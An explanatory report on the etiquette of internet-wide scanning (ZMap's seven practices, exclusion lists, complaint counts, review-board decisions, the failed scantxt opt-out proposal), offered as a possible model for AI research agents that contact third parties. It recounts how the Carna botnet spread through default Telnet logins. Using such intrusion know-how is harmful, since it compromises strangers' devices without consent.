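# Identification and opt-out rules from internet-wide scanning as a model for research agents

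## Background: scanning, ethics review and research agents

Internet-wide scanning means sending a small message to every public address on the internet, or to a large share of them, and recording which addresses answer. Security researchers use it to count machines, follow the spread of new protocols, and find out how many devices still have a known flaw. They cannot ask the owners of several billion addresses for permission first. Instead, since 2013 academic scanners have generally followed informal rules under which they identify themselves, stop when asked, and limit the traffic they send.

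In 2025 and 2026, another kind of experiment began to reach strangers' machines, and sometimes the strangers themselves. In these experiments, an AI system visits live websites, uses accounts or sends email, and decides for itself what to do next. The scanning rules are an obvious model for this work, and whether they are a good one depends on how scanning and ethics review operate.

### Addresses, ports and probes

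Every machine that outsiders can reach directly over the internet has a numeric address. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), an address is a 32-bit number, written as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 192.0.2.17. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, few enough for researchers to scan in full. The newer version, IPv6, has far too many for that.

Networks hold addresses in contiguous blocks. The number after the slash in a block's notation is the number of leading bits its addresses share. Addresses in a /24 share their first 24 bits, which leaves 8 bits free and makes 256 addresses. For example, 192.0.2.0/24 runs from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. A /16 leaves 16 bits free and holds 65,536 addresses. The /24 is the smallest block that the internet's global routing tables accept, as Heidemann, Pradkin and colleagues explain in *Census and Survey of the Visible Internet (extended)*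 (2008). Registries and providers also commonly delegate addresses in /24s.

One machine can run many services at once. A port number, from 0 to 65535, shows which service a message is for. Web servers normally listen on port 80, or on port 443 for encrypted connections. Port 23 is assigned to Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to a machine remotely.

A probe is a single message that a scanner sends without anyone having requested it. The most common type uses the opening move of TCP, the protocol by which two machines set up a connection. Normally the first machine sends a packet called a SYN, the second replies with a SYN-ACK, and the first confirms. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), in *ZMap*, the paper that introduced the best-known scanning tool, describe what happens when a scanner sends the SYN and does not intend to finish:

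- If the port is open, the target replies with a SYN-ACK. The scanner's machine then sends a reset packet (RST), which drops the connection before any data has passed. That makes three packets.
- If the port is closed, the target replies with an RST of its own, for a total of two packets.
- If nothing comes back, the exchange ends with the one SYN. There may be no machine at that address, a firewall may have discarded the probe, or the packet may have got lost on the way, and the scanner cannot tell which.

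Most probes in an internet-wide scan get no reply. When Durumeric and colleagues sampled the address space, port 80 was open more often than any other port they tried, but on only 1.77% of addresses. A SYN probe is 40 bytes long and does not log in or read files, and most owners of the target machines never notice it.

### What an operator can find out about a probe

Some network operators, the people or organisations that run networks, do notice the probe. They may see it in a log as a line with a time, a port and the address it came from. They can use that address to look up two public records.

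The domain name system (DNS) normally turns a name such as example.org into an address. A reverse DNS record does the opposite and gives a name for an address. Whoever controls the address chooses the name, so a university can give its scanning machine a name that contains the word "research", and anyone else can do the same with theirs. A WHOIS record is a registry entry that names the holder of a block of addresses and lists ways to reach it. These usually include an abuse contact, which is an email address for complaints about traffic from the block. If the scan comes from a campus, a complaint to that address will probably reach the university's IT staff before any researcher hears of it.

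Websites can also use robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages automated visitors should not fetch. A compliant program reads the file before it fetches anything else, but the file cannot stop a program that ignores it. Durumeric and colleagues point out that IP addresses have no equivalent. A network operator who wants no probes cannot say so in advance, and has to notice the scan, work out who is behind it and send an opt-out request. The scanner then adds the network to an exclusion list of addresses to skip.

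### Scanning before 2013

The first census of the internet was in 1982, when the network had 315 allocated addresses, according to USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California. Heidemann's group, at the same university, knew of no other census between that one and its own, which it began in June 2003. The group sent each address a ping, a message that a machine answers to show that it is there. It completed 16 ping censuses in the following four years. The quickest took 24 days and the slowest 191, though Durumeric and colleagues later said that one took about three months. The censuses were slow mostly because of the number of addresses and the probing rate. At 1,000 probes a second, which needs only about 256 kilobits per second of bandwidth, probing all 32-bit addresses takes 49 days.

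Heidemann and colleagues also tried one census with TCP probes, in late 2003, but gave the method up after it drew thirty times as many abuse complaints as the pings did. A TCP probe burdens the target hardly more than a ping, so operators presumably complained because they had learned to see it as the first step of a break-in. For the same reason, the group shuffled the order of the addresses so that no network would receive a burst that might look like an attack, and it kept a list of addresses that had opted out. Both practices were about a decade old when the ZMap team put its rules in writing.

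Other teams used more machines to scan faster. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, used three servers to look for every machine with port 443 open, which took about three months. The following year a team led by Nadia Heninger did the same in 25 hours by renting 25 cloud machines for around $300.

In 2012 one anonymous person scanned the internet faster still by using a botnet, a collection of machines controlled without their owners' consent. *Internet Census 2012*, which the author signed "Carna Botnet" after the project, describes the method. A small program tried to log in to one address after another over Telnet, with "root" or "admin" as both user name and password, or with no password. When a login worked, the author's software copied itself to the device and began scanning from there. The author had estimated that a device trying ten addresses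 a second would find another open one within an hour, so the number of scanners would double every hour. A first trial covered the whole internet in roughly one night. The finished botnet ran on about 420,000 devices, a quarter of the unprotected devices the author found. Most were home routers and television set-top boxes.

The author took some care. The program ran at the lowest priority, kept to about ten addresses a second on each device and disappeared when the device restarted. It avoided rarer types of hardware in case some of them controlled industrial equipment, and it did not inspect the traffic that passed through the routers. It placed a note on each device explaining the project and giving an email address for questions.

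The Carna botnet had a form of identification, a contact address and a limit on its activity, but it still intruded into hundreds of thousands of machines. Durumeric and colleagues called it illegal, as did *An Internet census taken by an illegal botnet* (Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann, 2014). Its operator's stated reason for the project was that it would be fun. Restarting a router removed the program, but the botnet searched the whole internet for open Telnet ports every 24 hours and installed itself again. When the operator discovered that a malicious botnet called Aidra was taking over the same devices, Carna began to switch off Telnet on the machines it entered to keep Aidra out. That may have protected many owners, but it also changed how their equipment worked, based on one person's guess that the collateral damage would be smaller than the damage from Aidra.

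A SYN packet from the Carna botnet looks much the same to the receiving network as one from a university. The note with the email address was stored on the hijacked router, where the recipient of a probe would never see it, and a WHOIS lookup would have led to the internet provider of an unsuspecting household. Since the packets looked alike, honest researchers had to distinguish their scans by using machines they had the right to use, not logging in to the devices they scanned, and making sure the source address led to someone who would answer a complaint.

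### Review boards and the Menlo Report

Researchers in medicine and psychology normally need prior review, which is approval from an ethics or safety body before an experiment starts. In the United States, this body is an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs a study's risks against its likely benefits and checks how the researchers will obtain informed consent. It can demand changes, refuse approval or halt a study that goes wrong. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, requires this review for federally funded research on people.

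The board's remit depends on whether a study has human subjects. The rules grew out of abuses in biomedical and behavioural research, where it is usually clear who the subject is. The current definition, which Stanford's *Human Subject* reproduces for the university's researchers, begins with "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains either of two things. The first is information or biological samples that the investigator gets by intervening or interacting with the person and then studies. The second is private information that identifies the person. The words "about whom" matter for network research because a probe to a router returns information about the machine, even though a person owns it. When Nosyk, Korczyński and Duda (2024), in *Guardians of DNS Integrity*, described a scan of 3.1 billion addresses to their university's board, the board found the study outside its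 scope because it involved no human subjects.

A group of network researchers, lawyers and officials had anticipated this gap. With money from the US Department of Homeland Security, they developed ethical principles for research on computers and networks, set out in *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012). Dittrich and Kenneally led the writing. A first version appeared for public comment in December 2011, and they amended it in August 2012, while the Carna botnet was running. Heidemann was in the working group.

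The report keeps the three principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, the founding document of American research ethics. Respect for persons means, among other things, that people take part voluntarily and with informed consent. Beneficence means that researchers avoid harm and systematically weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of a study and who gains from it. Dittrich and Kenneally added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers check which laws apply, are open about their methods and accept responsibility for the results.

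They also proposed that reviewers decide which studies deserve scrutiny by looking for "human-harming potential", not only for human subjects. An experiment on an embedded medical device or a power plant controller can injure someone even though it may have no human subject in the legal sense. The principle of respect for persons likewise extends to people who are not the targets of the research but are affected by it.

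The report allows researchers to ask a board to waive consent when they cannot obtain it, for example because they cannot identify the millions of people whose messages cross a major network link or warn the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. The Common Rule lets the board agree if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research could not practicably be done without it, and the subjects receive further information afterwards where appropriate.

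All this supports waiving consent, but it gives much less support to skipping review, because the review board grants the waiver. Dittrich and Kenneally observed that network researchers often did not know about the review requirement or assumed that it did not apply to them, and argued that the field would benefit from similar oversight. However, they did not recommend a particular means of enforcement, and they admitted that many boards lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a risky network study. For work outside the boards' remit, they looked to self-regulation by the research community, which offers some encouragement to a scanner who wants to proceed on published good conduct alone.

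### Research agents and the question they raise

A research agent is an AI system that, as part of an experiment, chooses and takes its own actions on live websites, accounts or email. Researchers usually give a language model a goal and tools such as a web browser and a mailbox. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks the next action. The agent may fill in a form, open an account or write to a stranger. The people and organisations it interacts with who have not agreed to take part are third parties to the experiment, like the owners of scanned addresses.

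Such an experiment can fall into the same gap as a scan. Suppose an agent emails a shopkeeper, and the researchers study only how well the agent handled the task. They could argue that the study has no human subject because they collected information about the agent and none about the shopkeeper. That argument would not be enough under the Menlo test, because the shopkeeper may have lost time or money, or acted on false information.

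May an experiment of this kind skip prior review if its agent identifies itself, honours exclusion and limits its activity? An agent identifies itself if third parties can tell that it is an experimental AI system and find out who is responsible for it. It honours exclusion if it stays away from sites and people that have refused contact, for example through robots.txt or a direct request. Because one email may do more harm than a million probes, limits can apply to the kind of action as well as the number.

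The history of scanning is the best evidence available on how such commitments work in practice, but it is not quite a precedent for accepting them in place of review. The board that Nosyk and colleagues consulted declined to review the scan because it saw no human subjects, not because the scan offered a way to opt out.

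## 2013: the ZMap team's rules for scanning without permission

In August 2013 Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan released ZMap, a free program that can scan one port on every public IPv4 address in about 44 minutes. It runs on a single entry-level server with a gigabit connection, the ordinary office connection in the team's building. The Carna botnet, a network of hijacked devices, took about an hour to do the same job.

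The paper that introduced ZMap has a section on scanning etiquette, in which the team explained why it scanned without asking permission, recommended seven practices to other researchers, and reported how many complaints it had received.

### How one machine could do it

Until then, most researchers had used Nmap, a general-purpose scanner that records every probe, waits for a reply and tries again if none comes. This works well for examining a few machines closely but is slow for billions of addresses, most of which never answer. Durumeric and colleagues tested Nmap and ZMap on a million random addresses. They estimated that Nmap, even when tuned for speed, would need 62.5 days to send one probe to every address on the internet, and found that ZMap was about 1,300 times faster.

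ZMap saves time by storing almost no information about the probes it sends. One part of the program sends probes as fast as the network card allows, while another listens for replies. To tell real replies from stray traffic, the sender computes a code from the target's address and a secret key for that scan, and puts it in packet fields that any genuine reply will reflect. The listener recomputes the code and discards packets that do not match. ZMap also does not resend lost probes. The team sent up to 25 SYNs to each address in a sample and estimated that a single SYN finds about 98% of listening machines.

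Attackers can scan just as fast. On January 29, 2013, the security researcher HD Moore disclosed flaws in UPnP, software that home devices use to find each other. The flaws let an intruder take over a device with one packet. Two weeks later the Michigan team scanned the whole internet for UPnP in under two hours and found 3.4 million devices that were still vulnerable. The team noted that an attacker could have infected them all in about the same time. An operator who saw a ZMap probe therefore had good reason to wonder who had sent it.

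### The argument for not asking

The team said it scanned without advance permission because there were too many address owners to contact and no equivalent of robots.txt let them refuse in advance. Durumeric and colleagues wrote that "if we are to perform such scanning at all", the most a scanner can do is try to minimise harm and let recipients opt out of further probes.

Someone could accept both reasons and still conclude that nobody should scan. The team's position also depends on the scans doing little harm and enough good to justify them. The team bases its claim of little harm on its traffic figures and the complaints, both discussed below. As evidence of the good, it cites what the scans found. For example, a certificate authority had accidentally issued a certificate that let a Turkish transit provider vouch for any website, and the scans found it. Google later discovered that someone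 had used it to sign a false certificate for Google's sites.

The harms that the team listed all come from the arrival of a probe. An unexpected packet has a small chance of causing a fault in a remote system, administrators may waste time responding to what they believe is an attack, and some owners may simply be annoyed. But a scanner can also do harm through what it learns, as one of the team's own experiments shows. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, has unlisted entry points called bridges, and the Tor Project gives each user only a few of their addresses so that censors cannot block them all. With two scans, the team located between 79% and 86% of the bridges. Tor's developers already knew that scanning could in principle expose them, and the team was demonstrating a weakness that censors might exploit. Still, a published list of addresses would be a greater threat to a bridge operator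 than a few packets, and none of the seven practices deals with this. The closest guidance is a separate remark that scanners should not exploit vulnerabilities or access protected resources, and should obey the law where they are.

The team discussed the ethics of its scans with senior colleagues and the local network administrators. Under the Menlo Report, a review board decides whether to waive consent. The ZMap paper mentions no such board, and as far as it shows, the Michigan researchers made that decision themselves.

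### The seven practices

Durumeric and colleagues offered their list as a starting point for others who conduct fast scans:

1. Work closely with the local network's administrators, to lower the risks and deal with inquiries.
2. Make sure the scan will not overwhelm the local network or its upstream provider.
3. Use web pages and DNS entries for the source addresses to show that the scan is benign.
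4. Explain clearly, in all communications, what the scans are for and how far they go.
5. Give people a simple way to opt out, and act on their requests promptly.
6. Scan no more widely and no more often than the research needs.
7. Spread the traffic over time or over several source addresses where feasible.

The researcher decides how much scanning the research needs and what is feasible. Nobody else has to agree, and the ZMap team proposed no penalty for researchers who misjudge either one.

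Two of the practices protect the scanner's own institution. The team checked with its administrators that the campus network and the upstream provider could carry a scan at full speed, because all the probes leave through one connection and congestion is most likely there. It also warned the IT staff who might receive questions about the traffic.

The team often sampled addresses to keep its scans no larger than necessary. To find which of more than 9,000 ports were most often open, it tried each port on a random 0.05% of addresses. The survey took about as many packets as five scans of the full address space, while trying every port on every address would have taken thousands of such scans. But the team scanned the entire address space every two hours for three days during Hurricane Sandy to track power and network failures.

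### Random order and the load on each network

If ZMap scanned addresses in numerical order at 1.4 million packets a second, a /16 block would receive all its 65,536 packets within about a twentieth of a second. To avoid this, ZMap visits each address exactly once in random order. The team used a method from number theory to generate this order without having to shuffle a list of four billion addresses.

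ZMap treats each address as a number and multiplies it by a fixed number *g* to get the next. It then divides by a prime *p* and keeps the remainder:

next address = (*g* × current address) mod *p*, where *p* = 2³² + 15 = 4,294,967,311

This *p* is the smallest prime above 2³², the number of IPv4 addresses. For suitable values of *g*, called primitive roots, the sequence passes through every number from 1 to *p* − 1 before it repeats. Mathematicians call such a structure a cyclic group.

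Halderman's *Fast Internet-wide scanning and its security applications*, the slides for a December 2013 talk, includes a small example with *p* = 7 and *g* = 5. The sequence starts at 4, and each new number is the remainder after multiplying the last one by 5 and dividing by 7. So 4 × 5 = 20 leaves 6, 6 × 5 = 30 leaves 2, and the sequence continues through 3, 1 and 5 before returning to 4. It visits every number from 1 to 6 once, in an order that looks haphazard.

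With the larger prime, the sequence covers every IPv4 address except 0.0.0.0, which is reserved. ZMap only has to store *g*, the first address and the current address, and the scan ends when it reaches the first address again. Each scan uses a new *g* and a new starting point, so the order changes. This prime has about a billion primitive roots, and ZMap needs around four random tries to find one.

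During a 44-minute scan, each of the 256 addresses in a /24 block receives one 40-byte SYN, so the block receives a packet every 10.3 seconds on average. Durumeric and colleagues give 10.6 seconds, which corresponds to a scan of about 45 minutes and a load of 3.8 bytes a second. A /16 block receives a packet every 40 milliseconds, or 1,000 bytes a second. A /8 block, which has almost 17 million addresses, receives one every 161 microseconds, or 250,000 bytes a second. The team considered these loads negligible for networks of such sizes, which seems reasonable.

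These figures are for one scan by one team, but an operator receives everyone's scans, and no single scanner can limit the total. The figures also cover only the first packet. In the team's surveys of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, a second program connected to every machine that had answered and collected its certificate. It completed 1.81 billion such exchanges between April 2012 and June 2013.

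Random order also suited the researchers, so they gave up almost nothing by using it. A brief network failure would lose the results for a whole region of a scan done in numerical order, but it does little damage to a scan done in random order.

### Saying who was scanning

Each machine the team used for scanning ran a small website on port 80. An administrator who found an unfamiliar address in a log could type it into a browser and read what the scans were for. On the page, the team explained that it was not singling out any network or trying to get into private systems, and gave an email address for exclusion requests. The team also set reverse DNS records of the form "researchscanx.eecs.umich.edu" for its source addresses, so that anyone who looked them up would see that the scans were part of an academic study at Michigan.

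For the HTTPS surveys, its largest project, the team went further by spreading each scan over 12 hours and 64 source addresses. At that pace, a /24 receives about one packet every three minutes, and an average of four from each source address over the whole scan. This is much less likely to set off intrusion detection software, which raises an alarm when traffic looks like an attack.

But spreading traffic also makes administrators who might want to know about a scan less likely to notice it, and if they don't notice it, they won't read the web page or ask to opt out. Durumeric and colleagues acknowledged that the balance was difficult, since they wanted neither to conceal their activities nor to draw IT staff away from real attacks. Their list includes both spreading traffic and signalling who is behind it, but gives no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

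### The exclusion list

ZMap scans the full address space except for a list of excluded ranges. Some are reserved blocks where a probe would be pointless, and the rest belong to people who have asked the team to stop scanning them. ZMap checks the list more than a million times a second, so each check has to be fast.

The team stored the list of excluded ranges in a radix tree, a structure that internet routers also use. Each range sits under the leading bits its addresses share. To check an address, the program follows the bits from left to right until it reaches an excluded range or runs out of matching branches. That takes at most 32 steps, however long the list is, and one entry can cover an entire provider.

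ZMap checks for exclusions when it generates an address, before it sends anything, so an excluded network receives no probes. That is a stronger commitment than scanning everyone and deleting some of the results. However, an exclusion applies only from the next scan and binds only the team that received the request.

### What came back

In about 200 scans over a year, Durumeric and colleagues received messages from 145 recipients, whom they sorted by type:

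| Sender | Responses |
|---|---|
| Small or medium business | 41 |
| Home user | 38 |
| Academic institution | 22 |
| Other corporation | 17 |
| Government or military | 15 |
| Internet service provider | 2 |
| Unknown | 10 |
| Total | 145 |

Most of the senders were polite. Some asked the team to leave them out of future scans, and others warned that machines at the university might be infected. Those who sent warnings had apparently either not seen the explanatory page or not believed it.

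Nearly all the messages went to the university's abuse contact or to the address on the scanning machines' web pages. A few reached the help desk, the chief security officer or the department's administrator, so it helped to have told colleagues in advance.

The team answered each inquiry and excluded 91 organisations and individuals, who together held 3,753,899 addresses, or 0.11% of the public address space. For comparison, the scans missed about 2% of listening machines because the team sent only one probe to each. Honouring every request did little harm to the research, mainly because so few people made one.

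Two internet service providers held about 49% of the excluded addresses. They averaged some 900,000 addresses each, compared with roughly 21,500 for the other 89 parties. Presumably the providers did not ask their customers before opting out. An opt-out request reflects the wishes of whoever manages the addresses, who may not be the person using the machine.

Fifteen of the responses were hostile, with threats of legal action or a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic to make it unusable. The team received retaliatory traffic in two cases, and the university's upstream provider blocked it.

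In the December talk, Halderman showed the same 145 responses but put the total at more than a trillion probes in over 200 scans, this time across a year and a half. That would be about one message for every seven billion probes, so the scans clearly did not cause widespread trouble that people traced back to Michigan. But the count leaves out people who noticed a probe and only blocked or investigated it, or who did not know whom to write to. The team also did not run similar scans without the web page and the DNS names, so the figures cannot show how much those measures helped. And because 158 scans that year went into the HTTPS surveys, most of the scans behind the figures probably ran at the slower 12-hour pace, which makes them weaker evidence of how people would react to scans at full speed.

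### The signal that nobody adopted

The ZMap team saw that opting out of one scanner at a time would become impractical if scanning grew more common, because operators who disliked it would have to find and write to every harmless scanner separately. Durumeric and colleagues therefore called for a standard way to signal refusal. A machine that received an unwanted SYN could reply with a packet with both the SYN and RST flags set. Normal replies to a probe have only one of the two, so the combination could mean "do not scan". The signal could instead be a particular set of TCP options, which are optional fields in a packet.

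The sketch had some weaknesses. The signal would come after the first probe, so it could only prevent later ones. Someone would have to change the software on the machine or on the firewall in front of it. A "do not scan" reply would also confirm to malicious scanners that something is there, which a firewall that silently discards probes does not reveal.

Exclusion standards were still on Halderman's list of future work that December. Nothing of the kind seems to have come into general use since.

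The nearest attempt came in 2022, when a contributor posting as Ollie IETF sent *Proposal for scantxt* to a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under the design on scantxt's project page, a domain owner would publish scanning preferences in a DNS text record named "_scan" or in a small file at a fixed place on the website. Ollie IETF explained that many legitimate scanners already offered an opt-out, but often only to people who opened an account and proved that they owned the machine. Scantxt would let an owner refuse scans without contacting each scanner.

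Unlike the 2013 idea, this would let a scanner look up the record before it sent any probes. But the record belongs to a domain name, and an internet-wide scanner works through numeric addresses, many of which have no useful name. The scanner would first have to find out which domain, if any, each address belonged to.

The reception was mixed. Farrell (2022) thought the idea worth considering but too complicated. For his own scans, he had put only a line of text and a web link in the DNS records for his source address. Only one person contacted him, and that person "did of course object strenuously".

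Levine (2022) understood why scanners would want such a system, but not why their "victims" would go to any trouble to help them. He argued that most scanning was malicious in practice, and recalled that spammers had once wanted elaborate schemes for people to specify which spam they would accept. He wrote, "If you have to ask, the answer is no." Worley (2022) asked who needed the proposal, since site owners like to appear in search engines and robots.txt already deals with those. He wondered which other scans were valuable enough for an owner to spend time configuring them.

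These objections about incentives also apply to the 2013 sketch. People who never asked to be scanned would have to do the work, and in return they would get only a little less traffic from the scanners that worry them least. Ollie IETF conceded that the signal would work only with legitimate, transparent scanners, and reduced the plan to a simple record that an owner could use to opt out of one named service. The day after the discussion began, Levine suggested that the list had covered the topic enough and should see whether anyone wanted to implement something.

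More than a decade after the first proposal, operators still have to ask each scanner separately to opt out. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, still considered the 2013 recommendations sound and relied on individual requests. Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Please Stop Knocking on My Door*, found that about half of the scanners they could identify had no effective opt-out.

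Even dn42, a small private network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, has no standard way to mark a network as off limits to scans, according to its wiki page *Network / Port scans* (last edited in October 2025). Members expect anyone who plans a scan to announce it on the mailing list first and to let others opt out. Advance notice is feasible there because members share a list, which someone scanning the whole internet can't count on. To mark networks as off limits, members have discussed using the routing system, the registry or the mailing list. The page also suggests a wiki table where people could enter their networks, but the table's only row is an example.

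## 2014 to 2022: how the rules became ordinary research practice

In September 2013, a month after the ZMap paper appeared, the security company Rapid7 launched Project Sonar, a programme of internet-wide scans whose results it shared with other researchers. *Scanning All The Things*, Rapid7's blog post about the methods, credited the ZMap team and condensed its seven practices into five. In this version, Rapid7 also told scanners to check the law and to coordinate with people who complain.

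Rapid7 also had practical reasons to behave well, since it needed hosting companies to carry its traffic, and they were the ones who could stop a scan. Some hosts locked its accounts even though it had told them about the scans beforehand. Some network equipment failed above 100,000 packets a second. Rapid7 settled on a limit of 500,000 packets a second per machine, at which a full scan takes about two hours.

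Rapid7 recommended spreading scans over several source addresses, partly because this reduces complaints. However, fewer complaints may only mean that fewer people noticed the scans. The same doubt applies to the ZMap team's slower HTTPS surveys and to the complaint counts that researchers later published.

### Adoption in published research

*Ten Years of ZMap*, by Durumeric and colleagues, reviews 1,034 papers that cited or mentioned ZMap up to April 2024, excluding dissertations and studies that used Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines. One member of the team read the papers and found that 307 used ZMap data directly and 53 others cited the team's recommended practices.

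The 53 papers are probably better evidence that the advice had spread, because they cite the advice without building on ZMap data. The count of 307 measures how many researchers used the tool, but not how many followed the practices.

ZMap also spread beyond universities. In the first quarter of 2024, it sent about 35% of the TCP packets in internet-wide IPv4 scans. None of the 100 networks that sent the most ZMap traffic belonged to a university, and most of the traffic came from security companies and cloud providers. Academic papers therefore describe the conduct of a small share of scanner operators.

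Researchers usually describe that conduct in a short ethics section. Nosyk and colleagues explain that the network researchers Partridge and Allman had argued that every measurement paper should include an ethical analysis for the community to discuss.

### What the ethics sections report

In *No Need for Black Chambers*, Mayer, Zauner and colleagues (2015) tested how well the world's mail servers encrypt their connections. This took far more traffic than a SYN scan. They attempted at least 551 handshakes, the exchanges that set up an encrypted connection, for each of about 20 million combinations of address and port, or more than ten billion in total.

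The team ran all these tests from one address. It gave the address a reverse DNS record and a web page, and listed a dedicated complaints address in the WHOIS database. Opening hundreds of connections to a server at once might have looked like a denial-of-service attack or had the same effect, so the team spread them over several minutes. It also tried the method on low-powered devices first.

Mayer and colleagues received 89 emails about their scan. Intrusion detection systems generated 52 of them automatically, and 16 were simple requests for exclusion. Most of the other 21 came from curious administrators, some of whom wanted to know how their servers compared with everyone else's, and a few were rude. More than half of the "complaints" therefore show that software detected the scan, but not that a person objected to it.

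One complaint did reveal real harm. The team's investigation uncovered a bug in Dovecot, a mail server program, that made part of the program crash. The scans had apparently triggered the bug on someone's live server despite the earlier tests. Dovecot's maintainers soon fixed it.

In *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!*, Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues (2020) needed a different way to identify themselves because they were looking for networks that accept packets with forged source addresses. They sent each address a DNS request that appeared to come from the neighbouring address. If the network let the request in and it reached a DNS resolver, a machine that looks up names for others, the lookup would arrive at a server the team controlled. The team also sent each address a second request with the true source.

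An operator who looked up the source of the forged request would have found only their own network. The team therefore identified itself in the content of the message. Every request asked about a name under drakkardns.com, and anyone who visited that name would find a description of the study and a contact address. Nine operators asked for exclusion, and the team removed 29,360,925 addresses from its future scans and from its analysis.

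*The Closed Resolver Project* (Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same work, reports the same nine requests and adds two exclusions in IPv6, one for a block of addresses and one for a single address. In a later scan, Nosyk and colleagues from the same group skipped everyone who had opted out of their previous measurements. They received no new complaints.

The same elements appear in *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The researchers made more than two billion handshakes with a million popular domains between July 2025 and March 2026. They used dedicated addresses whose reverse DNS records led to a project page with an opt-out. They also waited at least five minutes between handshakes with the same domain and closed each connection before exchanging any application data.

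These studies, together with the Michigan team's own later figures, report the following results:

| Study | Requests or complaints | Addresses excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman (2014), in *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* | 208 exclusion requests | About 5.4 million, or 0.15% of public IPv4 addresses |
| Mayer and colleagues | 89 emails, including 16 simple exclusion requests | Not reported |
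| Korczyński and colleagues | 9 exclusion requests | 29,360,925, equal to about 1% of the IPv4 addresses probed |
| Nosyk and colleagues | No new complaints | Earlier exclusions kept, number not reported |
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported |

The researchers reported all of these figures themselves. The figures don't show how quickly a team acted on a request or whether it missed any.

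### Why a few requests remove so many addresses

In the ZMap team's first count of excluded addresses, two internet providers already accounted for about half, because a provider can withdraw all its customers' addresses with one email.

The 2014 breakdown by Durumeric and colleagues shows the same pattern in more detail. It covers 157 organisations and individuals, fewer than the 208 requests. The 39 individuals together accounted for 102 addresses. Six internet providers accounted for 1,838,827, a third of the total, and 19 academic institutions for another 1,654,401.

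The nine opt-out requests to Korczyński and colleagues averaged more than three million addresses each. The researchers did not list the blocks, but the total equals 448 /16 blocks plus 797 single addresses. One /8, one /9 and one /10 would cover all but those 797. Most likely, a few very large networks opted out and the other requests hardly affected the total.

The number of excluded addresses is therefore a poor measure of how many people object, and it can also understate what a study loses. In the Michigan case, 28% of the excluded addresses had at some point hosted an HTTPS website, while only about 1% of all IPv4 addresses respond on the HTTPS port, so excluding 0.15% of the address space removed a larger share of what the team was trying to measure.

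One email can remove millions of addresses from a scan, so scan operators have reason to check who sent it. In *Ten Years of ZMap*, Durumeric and colleagues reported that they had found such checks necessary. They also let exclusions expire after one or two years because addresses change hands. The vast majority of requesters, they reported, did not ask again. Some may have stopped caring, and others may not have noticed that the scans had resumed.

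### What review boards said

Few ethics sections describe a board's decision. Neither Mayer and colleagues nor Korczyński and colleagues mention a board in theirs. Nosyk and colleagues consulted their board, which found that the work involved no human subjects. Wickramasinghe and colleagues report that their institution's ethics board reviewed the method of the 2026 study and confirmed that the team collected no personally identifiable information and that the study therefore needed no human subjects approval.

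Two decisions are weak evidence of what boards usually decide, and researchers whose boards stopped a scan would have had nothing to publish. Still, the two decisions agree, and the newer one suggests that boards' approach has not changed much.

As in the earlier case, the second board's reason had nothing to do with the web page, the reverse DNS record or the opt-out. Researchers therefore did not adopt these practices in exchange for exemption from review. Nosyk and colleagues explain that boards often do not evaluate research that involves only computer systems, so network researchers wrote their own guidelines for it.

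In 2024 Durumeric and colleagues asked researchers to treat the practices as good advice for most studies, not as requirements or as a basis for claiming to have acted ethically. They thought some scans might be better without attribution, and that honouring an opt-out could spoil a study that tracks a particular attacker. Because the list does not define when such exceptions apply, a researcher who claims one has to justify it on other grounds.

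### The 2014 study: who scans and who blocks

In their 2014 paper, Durumeric and his Michigan colleagues also measured scanning from the receiving side. They used a network telescope, a large range of unused addresses on which researchers record all incoming traffic. It had 5.5 million addresses, or 0.145% of the public IPv4 space. They counted traffic as a scan when one source contacted at least 100 of these addresses on the same port, at an estimated internet-wide rate of at least ten packets a second.

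In January 2014 the telescope recorded 10.8 million scans from 1.76 million machines. About 4.5 million of those scans probably came from Conficker, a worm that had been spreading since 2008. Only 0.28% of the remaining scans targeted more than 1% of the address space, but they sent 78% of the non-Conficker probes.

The team then examined the 25 most aggressive scanners. Every academic and non-profit group it identified explained its scans and allowed operators to request exclusion. Among the security companies, only Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, gave no information on the web pages of its scanning addresses. Most of the other scanners ran from commercial hosting companies or from China and gave no identifying information.

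The academic groups' perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the team could recognise research scanners largely by how they identified themselves. A research group that hid its identity would have been counted among the anonymous scanners.

To find out how many networks blocked scans, the team ran two simultaneous scans of port 443 on February 5, 2014. One came from the Michigan address range that had already carried out 390 HTTPS scans, and the other from a range at the Georgia Institute of Technology never before used for scanning. Both scans used the same random order, so their probes reached each target at about the same time. A machine that answered Georgia Tech but not Michigan had probably blocked Michigan. To rule out lost packets, the team sent three more probes from Michigan to each such machine.

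It found 194 organisations that appeared to block the Michigan range across whole sections of their networks. These blocked sections, plus individual machines that did not answer, contained about 1.62 million addresses, or 0.05% of the public IPv4 space. Including the missing machines would have changed the HTTPS survey's results by a larger share, 0.4% to 0.6%. Both figures are small, though the team described the blocked share as a lower bound.

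Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite this study as showing that the vast majority of operators do not see such scanning as a significant threat. Durumeric and colleagues were more cautious in the original paper. They wrote that the lack of blocking may indicate this, but left open whether operators knowingly tolerated the scans or had never noticed them.

Some of their results suggest that many had not noticed. More than half of the organisations that blocked Michigan did so only after more than a year of daily scans, and new blocks and exclusion requests were still appearing when the study ended. In 64 of the exclusion requests, the senders explained how they had found the scans. Half had seen them in firewall or intrusion detection logs. Others came across them in web server logs, or in records of failed connections to remote login and private network services, which suggests that some found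 them by accident.

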